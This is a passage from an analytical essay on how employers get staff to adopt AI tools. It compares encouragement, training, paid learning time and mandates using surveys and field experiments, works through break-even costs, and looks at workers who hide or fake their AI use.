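The best large-scale evidence on how employer support affects AI use comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers, software developers and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Among comparable workers, 83% of those whose employers encouraged chatbot use had used one for work, compared with 47% of those whose employers did not. Daily use was 21% with encouragement and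 8% without it.

Statistics Denmark sent the invitations to people's official digital mailboxes, and the researchers could match every answer to government registers of each person's monthly earnings, hours, occupation, employer, age, sex and wealth. They used the registers to check that respondents resembled the wider workforce and to track chatbot users' pay and hours. They found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours.

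Encouragement was not randomly assigned, however. Firms that encouraged chatbot use tended to be younger, more productive and privately owned. These differences were small, and all observed firm characteristics together explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. The gap in take-up also remained after adjusting for those characteristics and for each worker's tasks.

But no register records how good a firm's managers are. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, cites cross-national research in which better-managed organisations encouraged AI more and had more staff using it. Such firms may also attract people who would have tried a chatbot anyway. An employer can also start encouraging AI because many of its staff already use it. The 36-point gap is probably too wide for selection to explain all of it, but an employer that began encouraging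 AI might gain less than that.

A later version of the research, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, separates three kinds of support.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Supplied a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

The starting figure is lower than 47% because some employers that didn't encourage AI still supplied a chatbot or a course. Encouragement, which costs almost nothing, was associated with a larger difference than a company chatbot was. Free chatbots were easy to find in 2024, so price probably wasn't much of an obstacle for many workers, but doubt about whether the boss approved may well have been one.

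This supports the critics' view that an employer can get most people to try AI without forcing them. It gives less support to the idea that funding is what persuades them. The paper also defines encouragement broadly, and its examples include Shopify's memo, which made AI use part of performance reviews. The survey came before that memo, and probably few Danish employers required AI use in 2024. But a worker under a mandate would presumably have reported that the employer encouraged AI, so the figures for encouragement may include some workers who were pressured to use it.

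The differences between men and women suggest that low take-up has causes besides people having no use for AI. Without encouragement, women were 12 percentage points less likely than comparable men in the same occupation to have used a chatbot. With encouragement the gap was 5 points, and where the employer provided training it was 3.6. Men and women in the same occupation don't do identical work, but their tasks probably don't differ enough to explain a 12-point gap, and a course is unlikely to change those tasks.

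However, a single use is enough to count as take-up. Even among workers with all three kinds of support, only 28% used a chatbot daily. That may be the right level for their jobs, or many of them may have tried it once and missed its best uses. The survey results fit either explanation, so they don't test the critics' premise, which is about staff using AI where it is useful.

Whether staff use AI also depends on who gains from it. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains showed up in their earnings. Staff may still gain if AI takes over tedious work, but someone who puts effort into learning a tool and gets neither more money nor a better job has little reason to continue. Staff may therefore use AI less than a firm's owners would like, even if the firm pays for tools, training and time and everyone has judged the tool correctly.

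### Clear plans and trust in managers

Employers appear to have a similar influence in the United States. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 workers surveyed between 2023 and early 2026. The share who used AI at least a few times a week rose from 9.7% to 27.4% over that period. Workers who said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for bringing AI into its work were 27 percentage points more likely to use it that often, after allowing for their personal characteristics and their opinions of other aspects of the workplace.

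Trust in leadership had a much smaller separate relationship with use. A worker whose trust was one standard deviation higher was only 1.6 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. But trust may matter more than this, because workers who trusted their leaders were also more likely to say the plan was clear. Workers who had recently received meaningful feedback were also more likely to say so. Makridis thinks workers infer a strategy more from how their managers treat them day to day than from formal announcements.

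None of this shows that clear communication causes people to use AI. The same person answered both questions, and someone who uses AI every day is more likely to have read the company's plan for it. The finding is a good reason for an employer to explain what it wants, but it doesn't favour funded tools over a mandate, because a mandate such as a quota of 200 queries a month is also a clear plan.

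The panel also followed individuals, and these results are less favourable to the critics. Of the people who used AI once a year or less, 75% were still in that group the next time Gallup asked them. Since 2024, growth in frequent use has come mainly from occasional users who started to use AI more often. Some of the non-users work in kitchens or drive lorries and may have no use for it. Gallup also did not ask in its AI questions whether employers had offered paid learning time, so we can't assume that the non-users had everything the critics recommend and still declined. Even so, simply waiting for them to start using AI looks like a slow way to increase use.

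### Two divisions of a law firm

Arvind Karunakaran, the Stanford researcher who warned that mandates leave employees feeling devalued, worked with Roshni Raveendhran of the University of Virginia and Tami Kim of Dartmouth College to study what makes AI attractive to people who are free to ignore it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published an account of their research in October 2026.

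The researchers first interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services firm. Those who had to use AI said their work had lost its meaning, and they were less motivated to learn. One hesitated to learn new skills because "it feels like whatever I learn today will be outdated by next month". That worry is about the speed of AI progress at least as much as the requirement to use AI, and a training budget would do little to relieve it.

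The researchers then spent nearly two years observing two divisions of the law firm. The divisions were almost identical in practice area, size, pay and promotion structure, and the firm gave both the same licence for LawBot, the researchers' name for a tool that drafts contracts and non-disclosure agreements.

In one division, the manager presented LawBot to the paralegals as a way to draft documents faster. They used it only for their existing tasks and said they felt like "just another cog in the machine". In the other division, the manager asked the paralegals which tasks bored them most and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. They also got formal training, weekly lunches for sharing tips, question sessions with the supplier, mentoring on harder work such as legal research, and time each week to explore the tool. These paralegals began using LawBot for research and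 case analysis, and lobbied to attend the attorneys' strategy meetings. They used the tool 58% more than the other division and experimented with it 70% more.

This is close to the policy that critics of mandates recommend, but the comparison can't show which part worked, because the framing and the support changed together. Karunakaran says that employees would have dismissed the promise of better work as "cheap talk" without the support. That is plausible, but nobody tried the training and learning time with the other manager's message. Some of the extra use may also be the learning time itself, since an hour a paralegal spends exploring LawBot is an hour of use.

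The study also covered only two divisions, so it essentially compares one manager with another, however many people worked in each. A manager who thinks to ask paralegals what bores them may be better at the job in other ways. Neither manager seems to have made LawBot compulsory, so the study provides little evidence on how an offer compares with a mandate. The published accounts measure how much the paralegals used the tool, but don't establish whether clients got better or cheaper work.

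Other divisions of the firm copied the message about more interesting work, and AI use rose at first. It then fell where managers still judged paralegals mainly by the number of cases they got through, as Karunakaran explained in Canadian HR Reporter's *Want staff to embrace AI at work?* (2026). This is some evidence that an employer that funds learning time also has to lower its other demands by the same amount, at least for a while.

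### What training adds

Experiments can separate the effect of training from that of a particular manager's enthusiasm. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam on identifying legal issues. One group had no AI, another could use a language model, and a third could use it after about ten minutes of training. The model was used by 26% of students who had access without training and 41% of those who were trained. The trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained group with access, or about a third of a letter grade. Access without training did not improve performance.

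This is a large effect for ten minutes' work, and it involved no compulsion. But 59% of the trained students still didn't use the tool, even though it was free and permitted. Chen and Bao's imprecise estimates suggest that training helped mostly by getting more students to use the model, rather than by making existing users better at it. If so, a supporter of mandates could reasonably ask whether the other 59% would also have gained from using it.

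The law students' exam presumably suited the model, so it made sense to encourage them to use it. On a task the model tends to get wrong, training people to use it can make their work worse, as apparently happened with the consultants at Boston Consulting Group.

People may also need longer than a single session. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) studied the introduction of Microsoft 365 Copilot at an organisation with 550 licensed employees. Administrative staff rated it highly from the start, and their opinions changed only moderately. Scientific staff were more reserved at first, but their ratings of its effect on their productivity and workload rose markedly over time. The study attributes this mainly to users learning where Copilot fitted into their work. Its sample was not representative, but an employer going by the scientists' first reactions would have decided too early that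 the tool was of little use to them.

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested whether employers should also tell people how to work with AI. They ran an experiment with 388 employees at a training day held by the retailer Gap, where everyone had access to Copilot. They put the employees in pairs and assigned half of the 194 pairs to a more structured, two-part programme.

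In the first part, each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their area of the business. The comparison pairs could work however they liked. The structured pairs had to meet by video call, talk through the plan and ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. Of the 97 structured pairs, 71 produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 comparison pairs. The structured pairs' documents averaged 10.7 out of 22, and the comparison pairs' averaged 15.6.

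Poor logistics explain some of this. Of the 165 people in the structured group whom the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet their partner online, and only 37 used Copilot together as instructed. But the pairs who followed the instructions also scored below the comparison group. The structured group worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, so tiredness or technical trouble may have contributed. The AI model that graded the documents favoured longer ones. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from about five points to 3.3.

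The protocol prescribed a method in much more detail than most AI mandates do. Its failure is a reason not to make people follow an untested procedure under time pressure, but it is weak evidence about a rule that requires staff to use AI and lets them decide how.

In the second part, people worked alone on a response to three concerns about AI at the company. The comparison group first had ordinary training in Copilot's features. The structured group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" by giving it context and refining its answers through conversation. In the structured group, 77% of documents received full marks, compared with 62% in the comparison group.

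This evidence that the training worked is fragile. The difference in average scores was not statistically significant, and the researchers decided to compare full marks only after finding that 68% of all documents had them. In the structured group, 55% of people submitted nothing, compared with 37% in the comparison group. When everyone assigned to each group is counted, 67 of 194 people in the structured group produced a document with full marks, compared with 76 of 194 in the comparison group, so the advantage disappears. Frustration with the earlier protocol may have caused some of the missing documents, though.

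Farach and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, but they are frank about these problems. The missing documents may be the most useful result for an employer planning a training budget, because paying for people's time doesn't ensure that they learn anything. More than a third of the comparison group submitted nothing in the final exercise of a day that their employer had set aside for learning about AI.

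### What it costs

The critics' policy might cost a hypothetical firm with 100 office staff $128,000 in the first year. Licences at $40 a month per person would cost $48,000. Giving each person two paid hours a week to learn for eight weeks, at $50 an hour, would add $80,000 in wages, more than 60% of the total.

*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) describes how North Carolina's transport department gave about 175 employees Copilot for eight weeks in 2025. The department required them to complete an introductory course of one to two hours, then offered weekly training on uses such as drafting documents and summarising email. An employer can reasonably make a short course compulsory and still let staff decide afterwards whether to use the tool.

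If an hour saved is worth the $50 it costs, the invented firm needs to save 2,560 hours to recover its money. Over the remaining 44 weeks of the year, that is about 35 minutes a week for each of the 100 staff. If only 60 people use the tool, each has to save about 58 minutes a week.

The Danish surveys are a rough check on whether this is realistic. Users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, but savings varied widely between occupations and employers. The table applies some of the survey figures to the invented firm, assuming a 40-hour week.

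| Danish users | Working time saved | Hours saved per week | Users needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, not encouraged | 0.6% | 0.24 | More than 100 |
| Average user | 2.8% | 1.12 | 52 |
| Marketing staff, encouraged | 6.8% | 2.72 | 22 |

At the average saving, the firm makes a modest profit with 60 users. The programme is an easy decision for a staff of marketers, but a school with the teachers' savings would lose money even if every teacher used the tool.

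These savings are the workers' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. If all 100 people used AI but the true average saving were half what Danish users reported, the firm would fall just short of breaking even. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026) reports a Deloitte survey of 25,000 staff in Britain, which found that most people now use AI at work but the majority see very small gains. A saved hour is worth $50 to the firm only if the worker does something useful with it. In Denmark, most users said they spent the time on other tasks.

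Today's tools should save more time than those of 2024, but they can also cost far more. Companies reportedly spend $4,000 to $5,000 per employee each year on AI platforms and coding assistants. At that level of spending, and with the same learning time, everyone in the firm would have to save between 2.2 and 2.6 hours a week to break even.

The firm can limit its losses by cancelling unused licences. If it cancels 40 after two months, it saves $16,000, and the other 60 people need to save only 0.85 hours a week each for the firm to break even. The second year is much cheaper if staff don't need the course again, since saving about 11 minutes a week covers the price of a licence. But they will probably need some further learning time because the tools keep changing.

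The same arithmetic puts a limit on what a mandate could add. Suppose 40 people still decline to use AI after the eight weeks. If each would have saved as much as the average Danish user, the firm loses about $99,000 worth of time over the rest of the year, which is more than it spent on the learning hours. But people who decline after a fair trial probably have the least to gain. If they would save only a quarter as much, the loss is under $25,000, and padding and resentment could easily cost the firm more than that. The firm can't tell from the 60 willing users which figure is closer to the truth, because that depends on how much time the other 40 would save if they had to use the tool.

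## Whether a spell of forced use teaches what free choice does not

The 40 people who decline AI in that example may not know how much time it would save them either, since the surest way to find out is to use it. The strongest argument for compulsion is that people who distrust a tool tend to avoid it, so they may never see the evidence that would change their minds.

### How distrust of a tool can last

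*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. One cause is the "hot stove effect", in which people return to what has worked for them and avoid what hasn't. Someone who overrates a tool therefore keeps using it and discovers the mistake, while someone who underrates it stops too early to find out.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that people can come to underrate an option even if they only cut back on it after bad results rather than give it up. In his example, a learner tries an option twice, then tries it ten more times if the average result is good but only once more if it is bad. The learner then averages all the results. A bad start makes up two-thirds of that average, while a good start makes up only one-sixth. About 59% of learners end up with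 an average that is too low. Perfectly rational learners, who allow for the size of their sample, are right on average, but most of them still underrate the option. Staff who underuse AI may therefore be reasoning sensibly from what they have seen.

This bias shrinks as results accumulate, but another persists when people try a tool only on unimportant work. Imagine a saleswoman with 100 potential customers, half of them promising. Promising customers buy 20% of the time and the others 5%, whether she or an algorithm handles them. Because she distrusts the algorithm, she gives it 20 of the unpromising customers and handles the other 80 herself. On average, the algorithm makes one sale, a rate of 5%, and she makes 11.5, a rate of 14.4%. The algorithm looks about a third as good as she is, and it would still look that way after ten more years of the same practice. She could correct the error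 by comparing results for only the unpromising customers, but few people keep such careful records. If she had to use the algorithm for everyone, she would see her overall rate stay at 12.5%.

### Three weeks without a choice

*How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Xinyu Cao, Chenshan Hu, Jiankun Sun and Dennis Zhang, reports what happened when a large online education company in China took away the choice from salespeople in a similar position. The salespeople booked trial classes for prospective students, or leads, and had to find a teacher for each class. They could pick one from a list or click a button to have a matching algorithm pick. When free to choose, they used the algorithm for only about a fifth of bookings, and tended to save it for the leads least likely to buy.

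In 2019 the company divided 171 salespeople into three groups for three weeks. *Appendices for "How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption"*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, shows the screens that each group saw. The first group no longer saw the list of teachers, so they could book a class only by letting the algorithm choose the teacher. For the second group, the company disabled the algorithm's button. The third group kept both options. Afterwards all three groups had both options.

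| Group | Staff at the start | Earlier bookings made with the algorithm | Staff remaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm only | 59 | 21.3% | 48 |
| Manual only | 53 | 18.1% | 46 |
| Free choice | 59 | 21.5% | 47 |

The three weeks of forced use raised people's use of the algorithm over the following month by 15.8 percentage points, compared with the free-choice group. Sun's summary, Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, gives the increase as "almost 16%", which understates it if read literally. An increase of 15.8 points would take someone from 21% of bookings to about 37%, a rise of nearly three-quarters, while a 16% increase would take them only to about 25%. Salespeople also began to use the algorithm more for high-quality leads, which they had previously kept for themselves. Sun adds that the extra use did not fade over time.

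The effect did not differ detectably between new and long-serving staff, or between people who had used the algorithm a lot and those who had used it a little. Forced use did not seem to make people leave, either. Turnover was high in every group, but slightly more people left the free-choice group than the algorithm-only group. This is mildly reassuring about the harms of compulsion, but the requirement was too minor to give people much reason to resign, since they only had to click one button instead of another for three weeks.

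The company saw no detectable gain in sales. During the three weeks, the conversion rate, meaning the share of bookings that led to a purchase within 17 days, was slightly higher in the algorithm-only group, but the difference could have been due to chance. Performance afterwards was also about the same, and the researchers calculate they had at least an 85% chance of detecting a 5% change. The benefit was that salespeople spent less effort on each booking, according to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*. An employer who counted the extra use as success would be making the mistake Kerr described, unless the saved effort went into something useful.

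### Learning or habit

Cao told CUHK Business School that if three weeks of clicking the same button had simply formed a habit, everyone in the algorithm-only group would have carried on in a similar way, and they didn't. One person in that group increased their use by 85 percentage points, while another cut it by 42. People in the group whose conversion rates had risen more during the forced period used the algorithm more afterwards, and used it more for high-quality leads. The free-choice group showed no such link.

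This is good evidence that people responded to their results, though habit may also have contributed. But they may not have learned quite what the researchers think. During the experiment, the average conversion rate rose by 1.6 percentage points in the algorithm-only group and by almost the same amount in the free-choice group. Something other than the algorithm was raising everyone's sales, and people who had to use the algorithm may have given it the credit.

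Luck probably misled some of them too. The algorithm-only group made about 70 bookings per person in those three weeks, so one extra sale changed someone's conversion rate by 1.4 points. If the company had run the trial in a bad month, more of its staff might have decided the algorithm was useless. Their opinions did move in the right direction, because the algorithm was about as good as they were, but that falls short of the "unbiased evaluation" the paper describes.

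Cao and colleagues also ran a stricter test of only the change in the conversion rate of each person's algorithmic bookings. In this test, the link with later use was only marginally significant, and the estimate was too imprecise to separate clearly from the one for the free-choice group. The researchers think this is because most people had made few algorithmic bookings beforehand and so had little to compare.

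Before the experiment, staff mostly repeated what they had done the day or the week before and did not adjust their use of the algorithm to how well its bookings had recently done. This looks more like inattention than the hot stove effect, in which bad results drive people away. The forced period may have worked partly by making people notice results they had been ignoring.

### How far the result reaches

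In February 2014 a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, forcing some commuters to try new routes. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2015), Larcom, Rauch and Willems used travel-card records to see what people did once the stations reopened. Around one in 20 kept their new route, they report in *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015). The effect was stronger where the Tube map distorts distances more, which suggests that people had not known about better routes. The researchers also doubt that two days is long enough to form a habit.

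But most commuters went back to their old route and gained nothing from the disruption. A forced trial of AI is a similar gamble, since it takes everyone's time and brings a lasting benefit only to some. Suppose the firm with 40 reluctant staff makes each of them spend four hours trying AI. If ten of them discover uses that save 1.12 hours a week, the average that Danish users reported, the firm recovers the 160 hours in just over 14 weeks. If only two do, in line with the Tube figure, it needs about 71 weeks, and the tools will have changed by then.

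The education company's trial was also unusually easy to run, because its algorithm took one click and no skill. People have to learn to instruct a chatbot and check its answers. Three weeks of forced use may be too short for that, or it may be more useful than it was in the trial, because practice would improve people's results as well as their opinions of the tool.

Enforcement was easier too, because the company could remove the manual option from the screen. Every forced use was then a real booking for a student. No employer can stop people from writing a report in their own words, so enforcing a rule to use a chatbot usually means counting prompts or log-ins. The 200-query quota brought many more people to the Chinese medical-device company's assistant, but some of them, Gong and colleagues found, repeated the same questions to raise their counts, which teaches very little about what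 AI can do.

Salespeople also find out fairly soon whether a family has bought a course. The developers in METR's study had no such feedback, and they still believed after finishing their tasks that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Forced use without measurement might therefore leave false beliefs in place or create new ones. A trial will teach more in a job where somebody records the results of work done with and without AI.

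Finally, the algorithm performed about as well as people, so the trial did no visible harm to sales. The company did not know beforehand that the algorithm would perform this well. Cao said the original aim was only to evaluate the tool fairly, and that the lasting change in behaviour was a surprise. With a worse algorithm, the company would have lost customers for three weeks, although its staff would have had better reasons for going back to the list.

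Critics of mandates can accept these findings and still object that the experiment did not test the policy they prefer. It compared forced use with being left alone, and nobody in the free-choice group received extra training, paid learning time or a fair account of how well the algorithm performed. Once the company had evidence of the algorithm's performance, it could have shown it to everyone. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* itself suggests that educational programmes might correct people's beliefs. A firm would need to produce the evidence first, but it could do that with volunteers, or by sending a random tenth of each person's leads through the algorithm. The second method still involves some compulsion, but much less than a company-wide rule.

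An employer can also give people more control. In three forecasting studies, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and that they performed better as a result. In a field experiment at a drinks vending-machine business, Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* found that workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock, but became more willing once it took their own forecasts into account. Neither paper compares this approach with a forced trial, so it is uncertain which would persuade more people.

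### A mandate as a way to pay for change

Charity Majors, writing on charity.wtf in July 2026, defends mandates as "a funding mechanism", an argument that does not depend on anyone being wrong about AI. Learning a new way of working makes everyone slower for a while, and someone has to decide what work to postpone. By issuing a mandate, leaders tell managers that they know "some deadlines and standards will slip" and accept it. Without one, she argues, a company is in effect asking people to learn in their spare time while their managers still answer for the old deadlines.

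In her view, a mandate also forces leaders to set a timetable, work out what help staff will need and define success. She accuses leaders of "dishonesty and cowardice" if they reorganise a company around AI but won't tell staff plainly that the skills are now required, or won't give them time to learn. A quota enforced with fines would not meet her standard if staff had no time to learn.

One could reply that the funding is the useful part, and an employer can announce funding without requiring anyone to use AI. It could move every team's deadlines back by two weeks, pay for tools and teaching, and tell people to spend the time finding out what helps. At the law firm, paralegals with weekly time to explore an optional tool, along with a good deal of other support, used it much more than those without. Majors partly agrees, writing that a company with "the luxury of time" might not need a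 mandate and could "manage to outcomes" instead.

Her argument exposes a weakness in the critics' policy, because optional learning time easily disappears. A manager with a product to ship in March can always find a reason to postpone training, and staff who want to please the manager won't insist. But that is a reason for the firm to put the obligation on managers, by requiring them to release the hours and lowering the managers' targets to match. An engineer who spends those hours testing AI carefully and decides that it doesn't help has used the money properly, whereas under a mandate the same engineer would have to keep using it.

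Majors may still be partly right that people find a difficult change easier when everyone goes through it together. She also warns that forcing a change should be a last resort, and that leaders who do it "better be right". She expects people who are forced into something that doesn't work to resent it for the rest of their lives.

### Coordination and shared data

Some gains from AI come only when several people change how they work at the same time. For example, a sales team gains little from using AI to revise its forecasts every day if the factory sets its schedule once a month. *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change*, a theoretical paper, considers how closely an organisation's decisions depend on one another. If they are largely separate, a firm can use AI for one task without disrupting the others, but it misses the gains from making its decisions fit together. If a firm has ways to coordinate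 its decisions, it may do better to adopt AI as part of a redesigned system.

Free choice can fail even when everyone understands the tool. Suppose ten colleagues could each switch to a new way of working. Switching takes 3 units of effort, and each person who switches gains 1 unit for every colleague who has also switched. Whoever goes first loses 3 units, but if all ten switch, each has a net gain of 6. They may all wait for somebody else to start, and an order from management would end the wait.

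An agreed date for switching would also solve the problem. Once the other nine have switched, the tenth wants to switch too, so there is nobody to punish. This kind of problem calls for a clear decision about a shared process. Such a decision is a tool standard, which most critics of mandates accept. A personal usage target doesn't solve the problem, because ten people can meet their targets with ten different tools.

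The case for compulsion is stronger when a tool learns from its users. Sun points out that the matching algorithm needed data from wide use, which it couldn't get while salespeople kept their best leads away from it. Each person's bookings improve the algorithm for everybody, but by too little for that person to notice. An agreement is less likely to hold here, since anyone who breaks it still benefits from everyone else's data. The firm could require people to contribute or pay them to do so. But this argument applies mainly to systems that a company trains on its own records, because sending more prompts to a general-purpose chatbot won't make it much better.

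### Urgency, and the case of IgniteTech

Supporters of mandates also argue that companies shouldn't wait for persuasion to work, because a firm that spends two years winning people over may lose its customers to a rival in the meantime. The Gallup panel gives them some support, since three-quarters of the people who rarely or never used AI were still in that group when Gallup next asked. *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Joshua Wöhle, whose company Mindstone sells AI training, as saying that the technology is changing so fast that "it's the kinder thing to force people through it".

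A critic would answer that urgency also makes mistakes more harmful, because a firm that pushes everyone onto the wrong tool loses time it needs. If the threat is real, the firm can set goals that reflect it, such as a product by June or a lower cost per order, and staff will have good reason to try whatever might help. This answer is weaker where results take a year or more to appear, because by then a failing team may have fallen too far behind. Even then, urgency better supports a compulsory trial of a few weeks than a permanent quota.

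In early 2023 Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the business-software company IgniteTech, decided that AI threatened the company's existence. He introduced "AI Mondays", when staff in every department could work only on AI, not on customer calls or budgets. The company paid for tools, classes and outside experts, which Vaughan says cost 20% of payroll. Some staff refused to take part, and technical staff resisted most. IgniteTech replaced nearly 80% of its workforce within about a year, according to headcount figures that Fortune reviewed.

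Vaughan says the results were excellent. He reports that the company finished 2024 with earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation of nearly 75% of revenue, and that it can now build new products in as little as four days. These are the company's own claims, with no comparison group. IgniteTech also reorganised every division under its AI team and bought another company, Khoros, so nobody can tell how much of its profit came from AI. Vaughan gave no earlier profit margin, and replacing most of a workforce can change the margin by changing the wage bill.

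Even if every figure is right, IgniteTech's experience does little to support forced use. AI Mondays were compulsory and generously funded, but by Vaughan's own account they failed to change enough minds. He then hired people who already believed in AI, which avoids the learning trap but doesn't help anyone already in it. The technical staff had objected that AI couldn't do various things, and they may often have been right about the tools of early 2023. Vaughan mentions no results that they could have checked for themselves, whereas the salespeople at the education company could check theirs.

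Vaughan told Fortune that "you can't compel people to change" and that he did not recommend replacing 80% of a workforce. By June 2026 he sounded less reluctant. *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance* (Stoller, 2026) reports that he told a conference the company had spent a day a week on training for a whole quarter. He said that if he were doing it again, he would start by replacing people.

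## Why workers resist, hide or fake their AI use

The technical staff at IgniteTech objected openly, so Vaughan knew who disagreed with him. Most employees have good reasons to be less frank with a chief executive, and an employer that looks only at usage figures can mistake unwilling staff for willing ones. The fourth premise of the case against mandates is that compulsion creates problems of its own. Workers do resist AI in ways that cost their employers money, but some would do so even if they weren't required to use it.

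### Refusal, concealment, token compliance and sabotage

Refusal is choosing not to use AI. Concealment is using AI but hiding that fact or how much it helps. Token compliance is doing the minimum that counts as use and otherwise working as before. Sabotage is trying to make the employer's AI plans fail, for example by corrupting the data a system relies on or lying about its results.

An employer that treats refusal, hiding, token compliance and deliberate damage all as stubbornness will respond badly to most of them. A manager can ask people who refuse for their reasons, which may be good ones. People who hide their AI use will keep hiding it as long as admitting it leaves them worse off, so the employer has to change what happens to those who admit it. Token compliance usually points to a bad measure, and more enforcement tends to produce more token compliance. Deliberate damage may call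 for discipline, but it still helps to ask what the person stood to lose. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Atkin and others in Pakistani football factories, where workers misled the owners about a technology that would have cut costs. The factories paid those workers by the piece, and the new method slowed them down at first. More factories adopted it after the researchers offered a few workers about a month's wages to master it and show the owner.

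Surveys give a rough idea of how common each response is, but most of their sponsors sell something related to AI. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, surveyed 1,006 American knowledge workers in spring 2026, and 94% said they had used AI in the previous month. Glean's *Work AI Index* (2026), from another company that sells workplace AI, puts the figure at 87% of 6,000 full-time digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. The remaining 6% to 13% include people with no access to AI or no use for it, so outright refusal must be rarer than that among people who work at computers.

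Concealment seems more common. Nearly 80% of Atlassian's respondents said they were open about their AI use with managers and peers, so roughly a fifth were not. Glean found that 36% of the workers it classed as high achievers with AI hid how much it helped them. These figures measure different things, since someone can admit to using a chatbot but not say how much time it saves. In Anthropic's earlier interviews with 1,250 professionals, which Resultsense (2025) summarised, 69% of general workers mentioned a stigma around using AI. But Anthropic calculated such percentages from the themes people raised in conversation, and someone can mention a stigma without hiding anything.

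Some hidden use comes from enthusiasts. State of AI's *The Second Attempt* cites a Deloitte index, based on about 60,000 American employees, in which 43% of those with AI at work admitted to using tools that their employer had not approved. A mandate would do nothing for these people, who need their employer to approve better tools or explain the risks more clearly. The American Management Association, which sells training, reports in *Your Biggest AI Innovators Might Be Breaking the Rules* that such use grew even as staff came to trust their leaders more.

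Token compliance is hard to measure by survey because people who fake their use have little reason to admit it. Deloitte, which sells advice on avoiding the problem, warns of workers who "complete the minimum interactions needed to register as active users". The best figure comes from logs at the Chinese medical-device company, where 12% of the assistant's users stopped at exactly 200 queries. Employees also exaggerate how much AI has helped them, according to *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026). When an employer asks staff how many hours AI saves, some may overstate the number to look modern, while others may understate it to keep the saved time for themselves.

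The figure for sabotage is the least reliable. HCAMag cites a report that almost one worker in three undermines their employer's AI plans in some way, but doesn't identify the survey's sponsor or give its questions. If the survey counted declining to use a chatbot or using an unapproved one as undermining, the total could reach a third without anybody having damaged anything.

Heavy use doesn't prove that people are willing, either. State of AI also describes a Harvard Business Review study of more than 2,000 people. Workers who were very anxious about AI used it for 65% of their tasks, compared with 42% for the least anxious. The very anxious group also scored 4.6 out of 5 on a measure of resistance, compared with 2.1 for the least anxious, so a dashboard that tracked only usage would rank the more resistant group as the better adopters. Anxiety may drive people to use AI, or heavy users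 may see more clearly what it could do to their jobs.

### Who gains from the saved time

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) gives a fuller picture of why people hold back. It draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, Anthropic's model. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the counts don't represent the economy. Many of the details here come from a Chinese account of the study, 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026).

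Experts often have to write the prompts, design the workflow and check the output before AI can take over their work. One employee compared helping with such a project to building their own coffin. Applicants and contractors are the most likely to lose work, since only two of the 58 companies had abolished jobs through automation and laid people off, while two-thirds had cut back on hiring. But the fear is still reasonable, because employees can't know that their own firm won't lay people off later. People who build AI worry about this too. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* quotes an Anthropic engineer as saying, "I'm coming to work to put myself out of a job."

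Workers who feel secure may still have nothing to gain by being open about using AI. Of the AI uses for which interviewees described a benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, mostly by removing tedious work, and 1% gave them more rest. These figures don't measure how large each benefit was, but they fit the Danish finding that very little of the gain from chatbots reaches workers' pay.

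One executive found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to keep the ten hours a week for walking their dogs. A legal assistant called Mark wrote better letters with AI than his colleagues did, but when two partners at his firm asked him how, he didn't want to tell anyone because he saw his method as a personal advantage. An employer with a usage target would count these skilled users as successes, even though their colleagues learned nothing from them.

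An employer can often reward an employee for revealing a time-saving use of AI and still come out ahead. Suppose an employee has found a way to save ten hours a week that 20 colleagues could copy. If the firm claims all the saved time, the employee loses ten hours by speaking up, and the firm may never hear of the method. If the firm lets everyone keep two of the ten hours, it gains eight from each of 21 people, or 168 hours a week. The employee still loses eight hours, so the firm may have to add a bonus or a promotion.

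Another company in the study had an AI tool that could let document reviewers work twice as fast, and the company hoped to cut the next year's hiring by more than 90%. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Managers had trouble persuading people to take on twice the work and were considering offering gift cards. Requiring reviewers to use the tool wouldn't have solved this, since they could use it on every document and still work at the old pace.

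### Standing, quality and conscience

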